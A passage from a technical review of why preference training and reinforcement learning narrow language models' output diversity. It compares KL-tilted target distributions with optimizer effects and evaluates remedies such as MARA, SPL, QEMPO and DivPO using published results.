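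Another of Dymetman's examples, with three correct answers and two wrong ones, shows that the objective can favor a policy farther from the reference. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference proportions among correct answers, so its effective number of correct answers, based on collision probability, is 2.75. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 90% of those cases, which lowers the effective number to 1.23. The second policy scores higher at any beta below about 0.064. The tilted distribution scores higher than both, but if the optimizer can't find it, the objective favors the narrower policy at these values of beta.

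### Best-of-N sampling as a comparison

Best-of-N sampling applies a reward model without any gradient updates, so it can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the optimizer. If no two answers have the same reward and each is individually rare, best-of-N gives an answer the probability

π(y) ≈ π₀(y) · N · u(y)^(N−1)

where u(y) is the share of reference answers with lower rewards. This is itself a tilted distribution, with log u(y) as the reward and 1/(N−1) as beta. It is generally not the tilted distribution for the original reward, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers and ignores the size of the gaps between them.

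Under best-of-N sampling, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. A summary that the SFT model writes once in a million samples would appear at most once in 62,500 under best-of-16. A tilt with a small beta has no such limit. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N. For N = 16, that limit is 2.8 nats, and the divergence is about 1.8 nats if there are no ties in reward.

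With rewards of 0 and 1, best-of-N sampling matches the tilted distribution exactly. It returns a correct answer whenever at least one of the N samples is correct, and correct answers keep their reference proportions. However, the beta that gives this match varies by prompt. For best-of-16, it is 0.27 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.09 if it is right half the time.

For other rewards, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution under two strong assumptions. The model must draw every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward must be a sum of scores for individual tokens. If N grows exponentially with answer length, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution with the same KL budget shrinks to zero as answers get longer.

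The guarantee applies to the divergence per token, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token would still add up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The required number of samples also rises quickly with the KL divergence from the reference model, and a divergence of 10 nats requires at least 22,000 samples. The guarantee also assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which isn't true of real language models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the result extends to Markov chains, where each token depends on the recent ones.

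Yang and colleagues compared the best-of-N and tilted distributions numerically, using random reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000, so no set of outcomes differed in probability by more than about 7 percentage points. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats, which allows differences of up to 50 points. Best-of-N can approximate the tilted distribution very closely, but how closely depends on the rewards.

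In their summarization experiment, Kirk and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model as a control. Best-of-16 had across-input diversity similar to or higher than the SFT model's on EAD and SBERT, whereas PPO with the same reward model lowered it slightly. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that using a reward model cannot fully explain the drop.

The best-of-16 control does not show that PPO failed to reach its target distribution. Best-of-16 stays within 2.8 nats of the distribution it samples from, while the PPO policy may have moved much further. Optimizing the same reward more strongly could have narrowed the output even with a perfect optimizer. The comparison also covers only across-input diversity, whereas the formula directly predicts per-input diversity, which fell much more under PPO.

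Kirk and colleagues also used different temperatures, drawing the best-of-16 candidates at 0.7 while their diversity protocol uses 1. A lower temperature usually reduces variety, so this difference probably lowered best-of-16's diversity, which makes its result more striking. It also means that best-of-16 selected from a distribution slightly different from PPO's reference model.

PPO may have fallen short of the optimum. On summarization, GPT-4 preferred best-of-16's output to the reference summaries more often than it preferred PPO's output to them. If best-of-16 also had a higher average reward and a smaller KL divergence than PPO, it would score better on PPO's own training objective, proving that PPO had not reached the optimum. However, GPT-4's preferences are only a proxy for the reward, and PPO did better than best-of-16 on instruction following. Reporting both methods' average reward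 and KL divergence would show whether best-of-16 beat PPO on that objective.

### Two answers with equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simpler test on a real language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose uniformly at random between 1 and 2 and answer in a specified format. Either number in the correct format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and several betas, including values from 0.001 to 0.03.

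Most runs learned the format almost perfectly, but all except one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of those runs gave 1, which was more likely under the base model, and the others gave 2.

Because the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s among correctly formatted answers stays the same as in the base model, at every positive beta. GX-Chen and colleagues do not report the base model's ratio; the 15 to 1 ratio in their paper belongs to a separate toy example. If the base model almost never produced 2, a policy that gives only 1s could be close to the target. If the ratio was 3 to 1, the formula would predict 2s in a quarter of correctly formatted answers, and a policy that gives only 1s would clearly miss the target.

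The formula explains why most runs leaned toward 1, but the runs that ended on 2 contradict it whatever the ratio was. The target favors 1 and does not depend on the random seed, so different seeds should not produce opposite answers. The formula may also explain why the less common number disappeared completely, but that depends on the missing ratio.

The objective penalizes such failures only slightly. Suppose the ratio of 1s to 2s was 3 to 1. At a beta of 0.03, a policy that always answers 1 scores only 0.009 below the optimum, and one that always answers 2 scores 0.042 below it. At a beta of 0.001, the shortfalls are thirty times smaller. By comparison, using the correct format earns a full point of reward.

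GX-Chen and colleagues present diversity collapse as a natural result of solving the training problem correctly. The results on their task support this for the direction of the imbalance, but optimization must have gone wrong in the runs that converged on the less likely number.

### Why the leading answer gains ground

Optimizers can lose correct answers even without random error. Consider a policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. With no KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit is

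π(y) · (r(y) − E[r])

The update to an answer's logit is multiplied by the answer's current probability, so when two correct answers have equal rewards, the more common one gains faster. Raising both logits by the same amount would preserve the ratio of their probabilities.

The following example has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer. The gradient ascent rows show the result of following exact gradients in very small steps, without sampling noise. The other rows show the tilted distributions with the same accuracy.

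| | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 to 1 |
| Gradient ascent, 90% correct | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Tilted distribution, 90% correct | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| Gradient ascent, 99% correct | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1% | 14 to 1 |
| Tilted distribution, 99% correct | 66% | 33% | 1% | 2 to 1 |

A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward 2 to 1, but the pull on B's logit is proportional to both beta and B's probability. If beta is small and B has become rare, B recovers very slowly, and training may end long before the ratio returns to 2 to 1. This would explain why Dymetman's flexible policy collapsed when he trained it directly at a very small beta, and why starting from a policy trained at a moderate beta helped.

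*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the same feedback in GRPO and adds the effect of sampling. GRPO learns only from the answers it samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight, so GRPO can rarely reinforce it. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that was initially most likely came to dominate. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences in early sampling determined which one dominated.

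The growth rate that Lochab and colleagues derive depends on how many standard deviations a correct answer's reward is above the group's average. This margin shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the most likely answer gains probability more slowly as accuracy approaches 100%. Most of the predictable narrowing therefore happens while the policy is still learning to answer correctly.

Chance can continue the narrowing after that. Suppose only two correct answers remain, and the optimizer is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of every rewarded answer it draws. The common answer comes up more often, but each of its draws moves the log-odds less, so the expected change in the log-odds is zero. The log-odds still follow a random walk, which moves freely near an even split. When one answer has 99% of the probability, most draws hardly change the log-odds,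 so the policy stays near the extreme for a long time.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state a theorem about this drift for a policy that chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. According to the theorem, without a KL penalty and with a small enough learning rate, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO end on a single good answer with probability 1. They first show that the bad answer's probability vanishes, then argue that random updates favor whichever good answer is ahead.

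For REINFORCE with only two good answers left, "with probability 1" is too strong. A random walk that has no average drift, takes steps of limited size, and never settles at a finite value must keep returning to even odds. But the returns become so rare that a policy examined late in training will almost certainly put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the practical conclusion still holds. With GRPO, by contrast, the drift stops at this point because a group of all-correct answers gives no signal.

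In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that under policy gradient without a KL penalty, once wrong choices have disappeared, the policy's expected distance from an even split over the valid choices can't shrink from one update to the next. They also trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Accuracy on the training problems reached 100%, but the number of different correct paths kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair of endpoints, and accuracy on new problems declined at the same time. Adding a KL penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

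Dang and colleagues show that with a penalty (a positive beta), REINFORCE converges to a policy in which the good answers keep their initial proportions, as the tilted distribution predicts. Their theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes. In the two-answer task and in the low-beta runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues, models with a positive beta lost variety among correct answers that, by this theorem, they should eventually keep.

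*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the pressure toward collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. This describes the course of training well, but it is less accurate about the optimum, where equal rewards don't change the relative proportions of correct answers at any positive beta.

### Two kinds of bias

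*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes diversity loss under verifiable rewards to two biases, only one of which departs from the formula.

Selection bias comes from finite sampling. In this model of training, the developer samples answers from the base model and gives each correct one a reward of 1. Correct answers that are never sampled keep a reward of 0, as if they were wrong. With 100 samples, an answer with a probability of 5% has a 99% chance of appearing, compared with 39% for an answer with a probability of 0.5%. At a beta of 0.1, the tilt then multiplies the probability of each correct answer that was sampled, relative to one that wasn't, by about 22,000. The resulting policy is far from optimal for the true reward, even though it is exactly optimal for the estimated one.

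Reinforcement bias means that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. If one correct answer rises from 4% to 8%, another that starts at 1% rises to 2%. The gap between them widens from three percentage points to six, but their ratio stays at 4 to 1, as in the tilted distribution when rewards are equal. Reinforcement bias therefore preserves any existing imbalance between correct answers but doesn't reduce their diversity.

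### From verifiable rewards to preference rewards

The two-answer task, the drift theorems and the selection-bias analysis all assume that many answers have exactly the same reward. Preference rewards are rarely equal, so the target favors some answers over others, which makes the target's effect harder to separate from the optimizer's.

The uneven updates carry over directly because the gradient formula above holds for any reward. Of two answers with the same above-average score, the more common one still gains probability faster. The problem of unseen answers carries over too, since a reward model can't score a good answer that the policy never samples. Random drift should matter most among answers whose rewards differ by much less than beta, because with larger differences the target distribution already clearly favors one answer.

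GRPO stops updating on a verifiable problem once every answer in the group is correct. Preference training lacks this safeguard because a reward model nearly always gives answers slightly different scores. A group of equally good poems therefore still produces updates, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the differences in score. Preference training could therefore continue to narrow a model's output after quality has stopped improving, but testing this would require measuring diversity throughout a run.

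### Stopping early

Training can also stop before the policy reaches the predicted distribution. Suppose each update raised an answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward, apart from normalization. The policy would then start at the reference model and move through tilted distributions with smaller and smaller betas. Stopping early would have the same effect as choosing a larger beta, so the model would be more diverse than the formula predicts for the stated beta. Ordinary gradient updates follow a different path, so the equivalence is only approximate for them.

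When beta is very small, training almost inevitably stops short of the predicted distribution. At a beta of 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the target favors the higher-reward of two initially equally likely answers by 100 nats of log-odds. Once the other answer's probability falls far below one in 10,000, or about 9 nats below certainty, an optimizer that samples each prompt 10,000 times in total will hardly ever sample it, so the policy gets almost no direct signal to make it rarer. The policy remains about 90 nats short of the target. A diversity score based on sixteen samples can't detect this difference because the answer is effectively absent in both cases, so a policy can match the predicted score without being close to the predicted distribution.

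The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, probably because training moved them only a limited distance from the base model. They were trained without a KL penalty, so the formula predicts neither the 93% nor a collapse. The drift results predict that diversity will eventually narrow if training continues, but they don't predict when this would happen in a language model.

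These models seem not to have moved far from the base model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so their general behavior had changed little. Many of the fifteen test tasks, such as stories and summaries, also have no automatic check, so training with verifiable rewards probably affected them only indirectly. By contrast, when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a much smaller model on snack problems without a penalty, its correct answers to each problem became nearly identical. Beta was zero in both cases, and the amount of training, the range of prompts and the size of the model could all account for the difference.

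RL-Zero's diversity shows that removing the KL penalty need not cause a rapid collapse, but it is not evidence that the penalty is unnecessary. A useful follow-up would continue training on the same tasks and regularly measure diversity among correct answers. If the original training ended too early, diversity should keep falling as accuracy rises.

### How DPO misses its optimum

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it avoids the drift that comes from sampling. It can still miss the tilted distribution for other reasons, which directly involve the preference data.

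The first arises when preferences are nearly unanimous. Let h be the preferred answer's log-ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), minus the rejected answer's. DPO's loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp(−βh))

If a share s of raters prefers the first answer, the average loss is lowest at h = log(s/(1 − s))/β. At a beta of 0.1, this is 4 nats for a 60% preference, 22 for 90% and 46 for 99%. For a unanimous preference, it is infinite at any positive beta. In the paper that introduced IPO, Azar and colleagues pointed out that the KL penalty constrains the policy less and less as preferences become deterministic.

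Most preference datasets record one judgment per pair, so every pair looks unanimous, even if 40% of raters would have disagreed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting a unanimous preference exactly requires an infinite reward gap, which makes the KL penalty ineffective. This problem also arises when developers fit a separate reward model, but Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit the data, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the penalty work. DPO trains the policy directly on the preferences, so it has no underfitted reward model to limit the rewards. IPO avoids the problem by setting a finite target for the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, each measured relative to the reference model.

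β still matters in a DPO run of limited length. The loss gradient that increases h has size β/(1 + exp(βh)), which falls below 1% of β once h exceeds about 5/β. That is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 0.01. Training on many similar pairs with conflicting judgments also restrains the policy. But the stopping point also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so β alone does not determine how much diversity remains.

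The second problem is that a pair constrains only the ratio between its two answers. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 10% each and divides the other 80% among answers outside the pair. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and beta is 1. The loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as likely as B. Both of these policies achieve that:

| | A | B | Answers outside the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
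| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Policy 1 | 14.6% | 5.4% | 80% |
| Policy 2 | 0.27% | 0.10% | 99.6% |

In the second policy, the preferred answer is much less likely than it was before training. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and they found that the lost probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

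Displacement can change diversity in either direction. Output becomes more varied if the lost probability spreads over many answers, but it narrows if that probability gathers on one answer that no rater has judged, even though nothing in the data favors that answer. The tilted-distribution formula would determine which happens, but it requires the reward of every answer, and the preference pairs do not supply those rewards.

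This weakens the prediction that RLHF and DPO reach the same diversity when they share a reward, beta and reference model. The prediction holds at their common optimum, but a finite set of preference pairs may not identify that optimum for DPO. It is also unclear why Olmo 3 lost diversity during DPO. The 23-point drop in the Instruct lineage could come from the tilt, from unanimous labels that pushed the policy too far, or from probability that moved to answers outside the pairs.

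A DPO model is by definition the tilted distribution for its implied reward, so that reward can't be used to distinguish these explanations. A test needs a reward fitted separately to the same preferences. Weighting samples from the SFT model by that reward would give the predicted diversity, if the effective sample size is large enough. Tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers during training would show whether both fall, which would indicate displacement.

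## Experiments that change the training objective

If models lose variety because the tilted distribution is too narrow, training them toward a broader one should make their output more varied. Several groups have tried this, mostly to fix the loss of variety rather than to test the formula. Comparing two objectives still tests the formula if the rest of the training stays the same.

### Broader targets

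The tilted distribution magnifies differences in reward, and it keeps any imbalance that the reference model had between equally good answers. MARA, short for mode anchored reward augmentation, removes both effects among good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ. As an anchor, z, they choose the good answer with the highest reference probability. Poor answers keep their rewards, and every good answer gets the new reward

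r̄(y) = r(z) + β log(π₀(z) / π₀(y))

so good answers that are rare under the reference model earn a bonus. In the tilted distribution this bonus cancels π₀(y), which leaves

π*(y) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β) if r(y) ≥ τ, and π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) otherwise

The expression for good answers does not depend on y, so all good answers are equally likely. Nobody can list every good answer, so GX-Chen and colleagues pick the anchor from each batch of samples. Where rewards have no natural cutoff, they set τ at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

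*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each answer by the answer's current probability. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward, so correct answers with equal rewards are equally likely.

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), by Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part penalizes text that is unlikely under the reference model, and the other rewards entropy. Ordinary training gives both the weight β. SPL gives entropy its own weight, γ:

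maximize E[r(y)] + γ H(π) + β E[log π₀(y)]

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/γ) · exp(r(y)/γ)

This is the ordinary tilted distribution raised to the power β/γ, so it is flatter whenever γ is larger than β.

Pan and colleagues look for the policy with the highest entropy among all those that earn at least a given average reward. Their method, QEMPO, has the target

π*(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y))

where the required reward determines λ. The reference model has dropped out. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference model, and its target is

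π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(λ₂/(1+λ₂)) · exp(λ₁ r(y)/(1+λ₂))

The table shows these targets for the four answers in the first worked example, which have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0. Beta is 0.1, MARA's threshold is 0.9, γ is 0.2, and QEMPO has to match the average reward of the tilted distribution.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Effective number |
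|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.654 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.98 | 2.45 |
| MARA | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.97 | 3.02 |
| SPL | 0.480 | 0.252 | 0.028 | 0.240 | 0.96 | 3.13 |
| QEMPO | 0.414 | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.414 | 0.98 | 2.87 |

QEMPO increases variety without lowering reward because D, which is as good as A, no longer has to be rare. SPL has the highest effective number, but partly because it brings back the poor answer C.

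These targets spread probability over individual strings, but in real text one idea can have far more good phrasings than another. If one idea has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, 99% of the good output under MARA's target expresses the first idea. A target can therefore have more entropy than the tilted distribution but less variety in meaning.

### MARA on open-ended requests

GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English chatbot requests, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt at temperature 1. Their baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. They ran MARA on top of an RLOO-style algorithm, once with the usual KL penalty and once with forward KL.

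In the table, "distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten answers differ in substance, and the test reward comes from a second reward model. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
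| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.568 ± 0.012 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

With the usual penalty, MARA gave 0.26 more distinct answers than RLOO. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.34, so it could easily be chance. The forward-KL version gained 0.74, about two standard errors. All the models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but the published errors don't appear to cover variation between training runs. The forward-KL version also changes both the penalty and the rewards, so we can't tell how much of the 0.74 is due to MARA without a run that combines forward KL with ordinary rewards.

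RLOO also caused little loss for MARA to correct on this measure, scoring 3.88 against the starting model's 4.01. Embedding diversity did fall under RLOO, from 0.220 to 0.192, a drop of more than two standard errors. Neither version of MARA recovered that loss, despite training toward a broader target.

GX-Chen and colleagues write on the project's web page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, and that collapse follows from correctly matching the optimal distribution. The rewards in the table support the claim about quality, but the results don't establish the cause of collapse because the measured diversity moved in different directions.

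The mismatch may arise because MARA is designed to give every good string equal probability. MARA did better in the two-answer task, where each answer is essentially one string and many runs ended near an even split. In a drug-design experiment, where a model writes molecules as text, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on one task, and the standard method found 6,569. MARA's molecules were not more varied in structure (a diversity score of 0.761, against 0.766 for the standard method). The gain in the number of molecules also depended on a scaling parameter, and at one setting on a second task MARA found fewer than the standard method.

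### Soft Preference Learning and temperature

The ratio γ/β works like a temperature for whole answers, which Slocum and colleagues call a global temperature. The usual sampling temperature acts on one token at a time and can change which answer is most likely. For example, a model might give three possible answers probabilities of 42%, 30% and 28%, with the first and third starting with the same token. A token temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to about 33%, 40% and 27%, making the second answer the most likely. A global temperature of 2 gives about 38%, 32% and 31%, which keeps the original order.

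Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with SPL, using a β of 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. SPL had the better trade-off in all nine comparisons when DPO used plain temperature scaling, and in six when DPO could also use samplers that cut off unlikely tokens. In stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 varied the names but produced many non-words, while SPL at a global temperature of 2 gave similar variety with much less damage to the text.

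More variety also helped on hard math problems when only one of many attempts had to be correct. With 128 attempts per problem, SPL at a global temperature of 1.1 solved 58% of the hard GSM8K problems at least once, compared with 54% for DPO at a token temperature of 1.1 and 49% at 1. On medium problems, ordinary DPO was best, at 85% compared with 81% for SPL. SPL's advantage on hard problems was no longer consistent when both methods used min-p, a sampler that drops tokens far less likely than the top one.

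Quality falls at high global temperatures. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy preference labels are one reason, because a sharper target averages out raters' mistakes. The weaker influence of the reference model is probably another. With β at 0.1 and γ at 1, a string that is 100 nats less likely than another under the reference model is only 10 nats less likely under the target if the two have equal rewards. Bad strings vastly outnumber good ones, so the bad ones together can make up a large share of the output even if each is less likely than any good answer.

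SPL's success is weak evidence about why DPO narrowed the model. If raters have a typicality bias of strength α, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, SPL's target is π₀(y)^((β+α)/γ) · exp(q(y)/γ), and setting γ to α + β makes the exponent on π₀ equal to 1. But a higher γ would broaden the output just as well if raters had no bias and a small β had caused the narrowing.

### Entropy under a quality constraint

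For training on preference pairs, QEMPO-KL and SPL have the same loss function, with β = λ₂/λ₁ and γ = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁, although Pan and colleagues present them as distinct methods and use SPL as a baseline. The settings for QEMPO-KL correspond to SPL with a β of 0.01 and a global temperature of 1.4. Any difference between their scores must come from the settings, other training details or chance.

The table shows average diversity across wording, meaning and syntax, followed by the quality score GPT-4o gave on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. All the trained models used UltraFeedback, and the RLHF baseline follows a DPO recipe with a beta of 0.01.

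| Model | Before training | RLHF | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

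QEMPO beat RLHF on both quality and diversity for all four models. QEMPO-KL was more diverse than RLHF on average, but its quality was lower on both Llama models. On the larger Llama model, its quality was also below the starting model's, and its wording was less varied than RLHF's. SPL did even worse on that model and was less diverse than RLHF, even though SPL's target distribution is flatter.

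These results fit the idea that a broader target helps, but it is hard to conclude from them that QEMPO removed a cause of diversity loss. RLHF had changed diversity only slightly, with effects ranging from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.5. QEMPO raised three of the four models above their starting level, so it added diversity that RLHF had not removed.

The models had probably not reached their targets either. On the smallest Qwen model, Pan and colleagues varied 1/λ from 0.001 to 0.01. Under QEMPO's formula, this should change the log-odds between any two answers by a factor of ten, but average diversity rose only from 41.8 to 43.6. They trained for only one pass over the data at a low learning rate, which may also explain why the text stayed coherent even though QEMPO's loss has no reference model to suppress nonsense. The maximum-entropy theorem requires a λ that meets the reward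 constraint exactly, but Pan and colleagues set λ by hand in these runs.

In reinforcement learning on math problems, entropy rose too far and rewards fell sharply, because the model could lower its loss by making wrong answers more random. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the entropy-raising term only to correct outputs. With this change, QEMPO matched RLHF on single attempts and outperformed it when many attempts were allowed.

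### Different pairs, same loss

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep DPO's loss but change the pairs the model trains on. They sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them. DPO usually pairs the best answer with the worst. Their method, DivPO, uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer and the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer. Unusualness can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by a language model's judgment.

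If rarity is measured by reference probability, DivPO roughly adds a reward of κ for each nat of rarity, and the target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 − κ/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the typicality formula with its sign reversed.

One test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city and occupation in a fixed format. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was valid and 0 otherwise. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different names by the number of valid answers. This share was 30% before training, 23% after DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and 12% after online DPO, which draws new answers as the model changes. Online DivPO reached 52% when it used word frequency.

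The percentages are not directly comparable, because names repeat more often in a larger sample and the starting model gave only 4,551 valid answers. Those contained about 1,390 different names. DPO on fixed pairs gave about 2,280 different names in 9,925 valid answers, so its lower percentage may not reflect a loss of diversity. Online DPO did lose diversity, giving only about 1,160 different names in 9,999 valid answers.

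All valid answers had the same reward, so under the formula they should have kept the starting model's proportions. A valid sample more than twice as large should then have contained more distinct names, but it contained fewer. The narrowing under online DPO therefore came from the training process, not the tilted distribution. DivPO, which changed what the model learned to prefer, still reversed the narrowing and produced about 5,190 distinct names.

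In story writing, DivPO's gains in diversity came with lower quality. When models listed five keywords for a story title, a version of DivPO that accepted preferred answers from the top 30% of the reward range produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward-model score was 6% lower. The unmodified Llama model then wrote full stories from the keywords. With a cutoff of 1%, the stories were no more varied than those written from DPO's keywords. With a cutoff of 50%, they were the most varied, but their quality score fell below that of stories written from the starting model's keywords.

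### Other divergences

An older approach replaces the KL penalty with another member of the family of f-divergences, which compare two distributions through a convex function f of the ratio between them. If f is smooth and strictly convex, the optimum has the form

π*(y) = π₀(y) · g((r(y) − c)/β)

wherever the probability is positive. Here g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The choice of f changes how strongly the target responds to reward gaps. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio whatever f is, so no penalty of this kind gives a rare correct answer a better chance against a common one at the optimum.

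*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tried several divergence penalties in DPO. The usual reverse KL penalty typically gave the best alignment with preferences but reduced diversity, while other penalties gave up some alignment for more diversity. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) instead fixed the target distribution and varied the divergence used to train toward it. Different divergences gave different trade-offs between alignment and diversity, and Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, often did better than forward KL. Runs that reached the same target exactly would be equally diverse, so diversity also depends on the path training takes and how closely it approximates the target.

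Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to verifiable rewards in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and measured pass@16. On the Bird benchmark, pass@16 fell from 75.0% to 67.7% under GRPO without a penalty, to 71.8% with the usual KL penalty, to 71.6% with forward KL and to 72.4% with Jensen-Shannon. On Spider, which was not used in training, it fell from 93.2% to 80.6% under GRPO with or without the usual KL penalty, to 85.7% with forward KL and to 84.1% with Jensen-Shannon. The new penalties prevented part of the loss on both benchmarks, but on Bird the usual penalty did about as well.

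As well as changing the divergence, Li and colleagues applied the penalty in the new versions only to questions the model already answered correctly at least six times out of eight, and used rewards only on the rest. With forward KL, the penalty amounts to more supervised training on the model's own correct answers. That could preserve old skills without changing the target's mix of correct answers, and pass@16 would rise whether or not that mix changed.

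*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a different way to encourage exploration, reports that weakening the KL penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers single-attempt accuracy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine showing that an entropy bonus does not prevent collapse once a policy is confident in a suboptimal solution.

### From remedy to cause

Changing the training objective changes both the optimum and every update on the way to it. MARA gives rare good answers a higher reward throughout training, and an entropy bonus discourages the model from concentrating probability on whichever answer currently dominates. Both would slow the drift toward the leading answer even if the original target distribution had been broad enough. More varied output after such a change therefore shows that the objective influences diversity, but a faulty optimizer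 could still have caused the original loss of diversity.

The size of the diversity gain would be better evidence than its direction. A researcher could predict the diversity under each objective by weighting one set of reference samples by the ordinary target and by the new one, then train a model on each objective. If the target causes the loss of diversity, both models should match their predictions. If the ordinary model is less diverse than predicted and only the new one matches, the optimizer is the more likely cause. Verifiable rewards suit this test because the weighted samples remain reliable at small betas.

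The starting models limit what the diversity results for MARA, QEMPO and DivPO can show. All were chat or instruction-tuned models that had already lost diversity in earlier training. A method that returned such a model to its starting level of diversity would not undo the earlier loss. In Olmo 3's Think lineage, where nearly all the loss came at SFT, such a method would recover very little.
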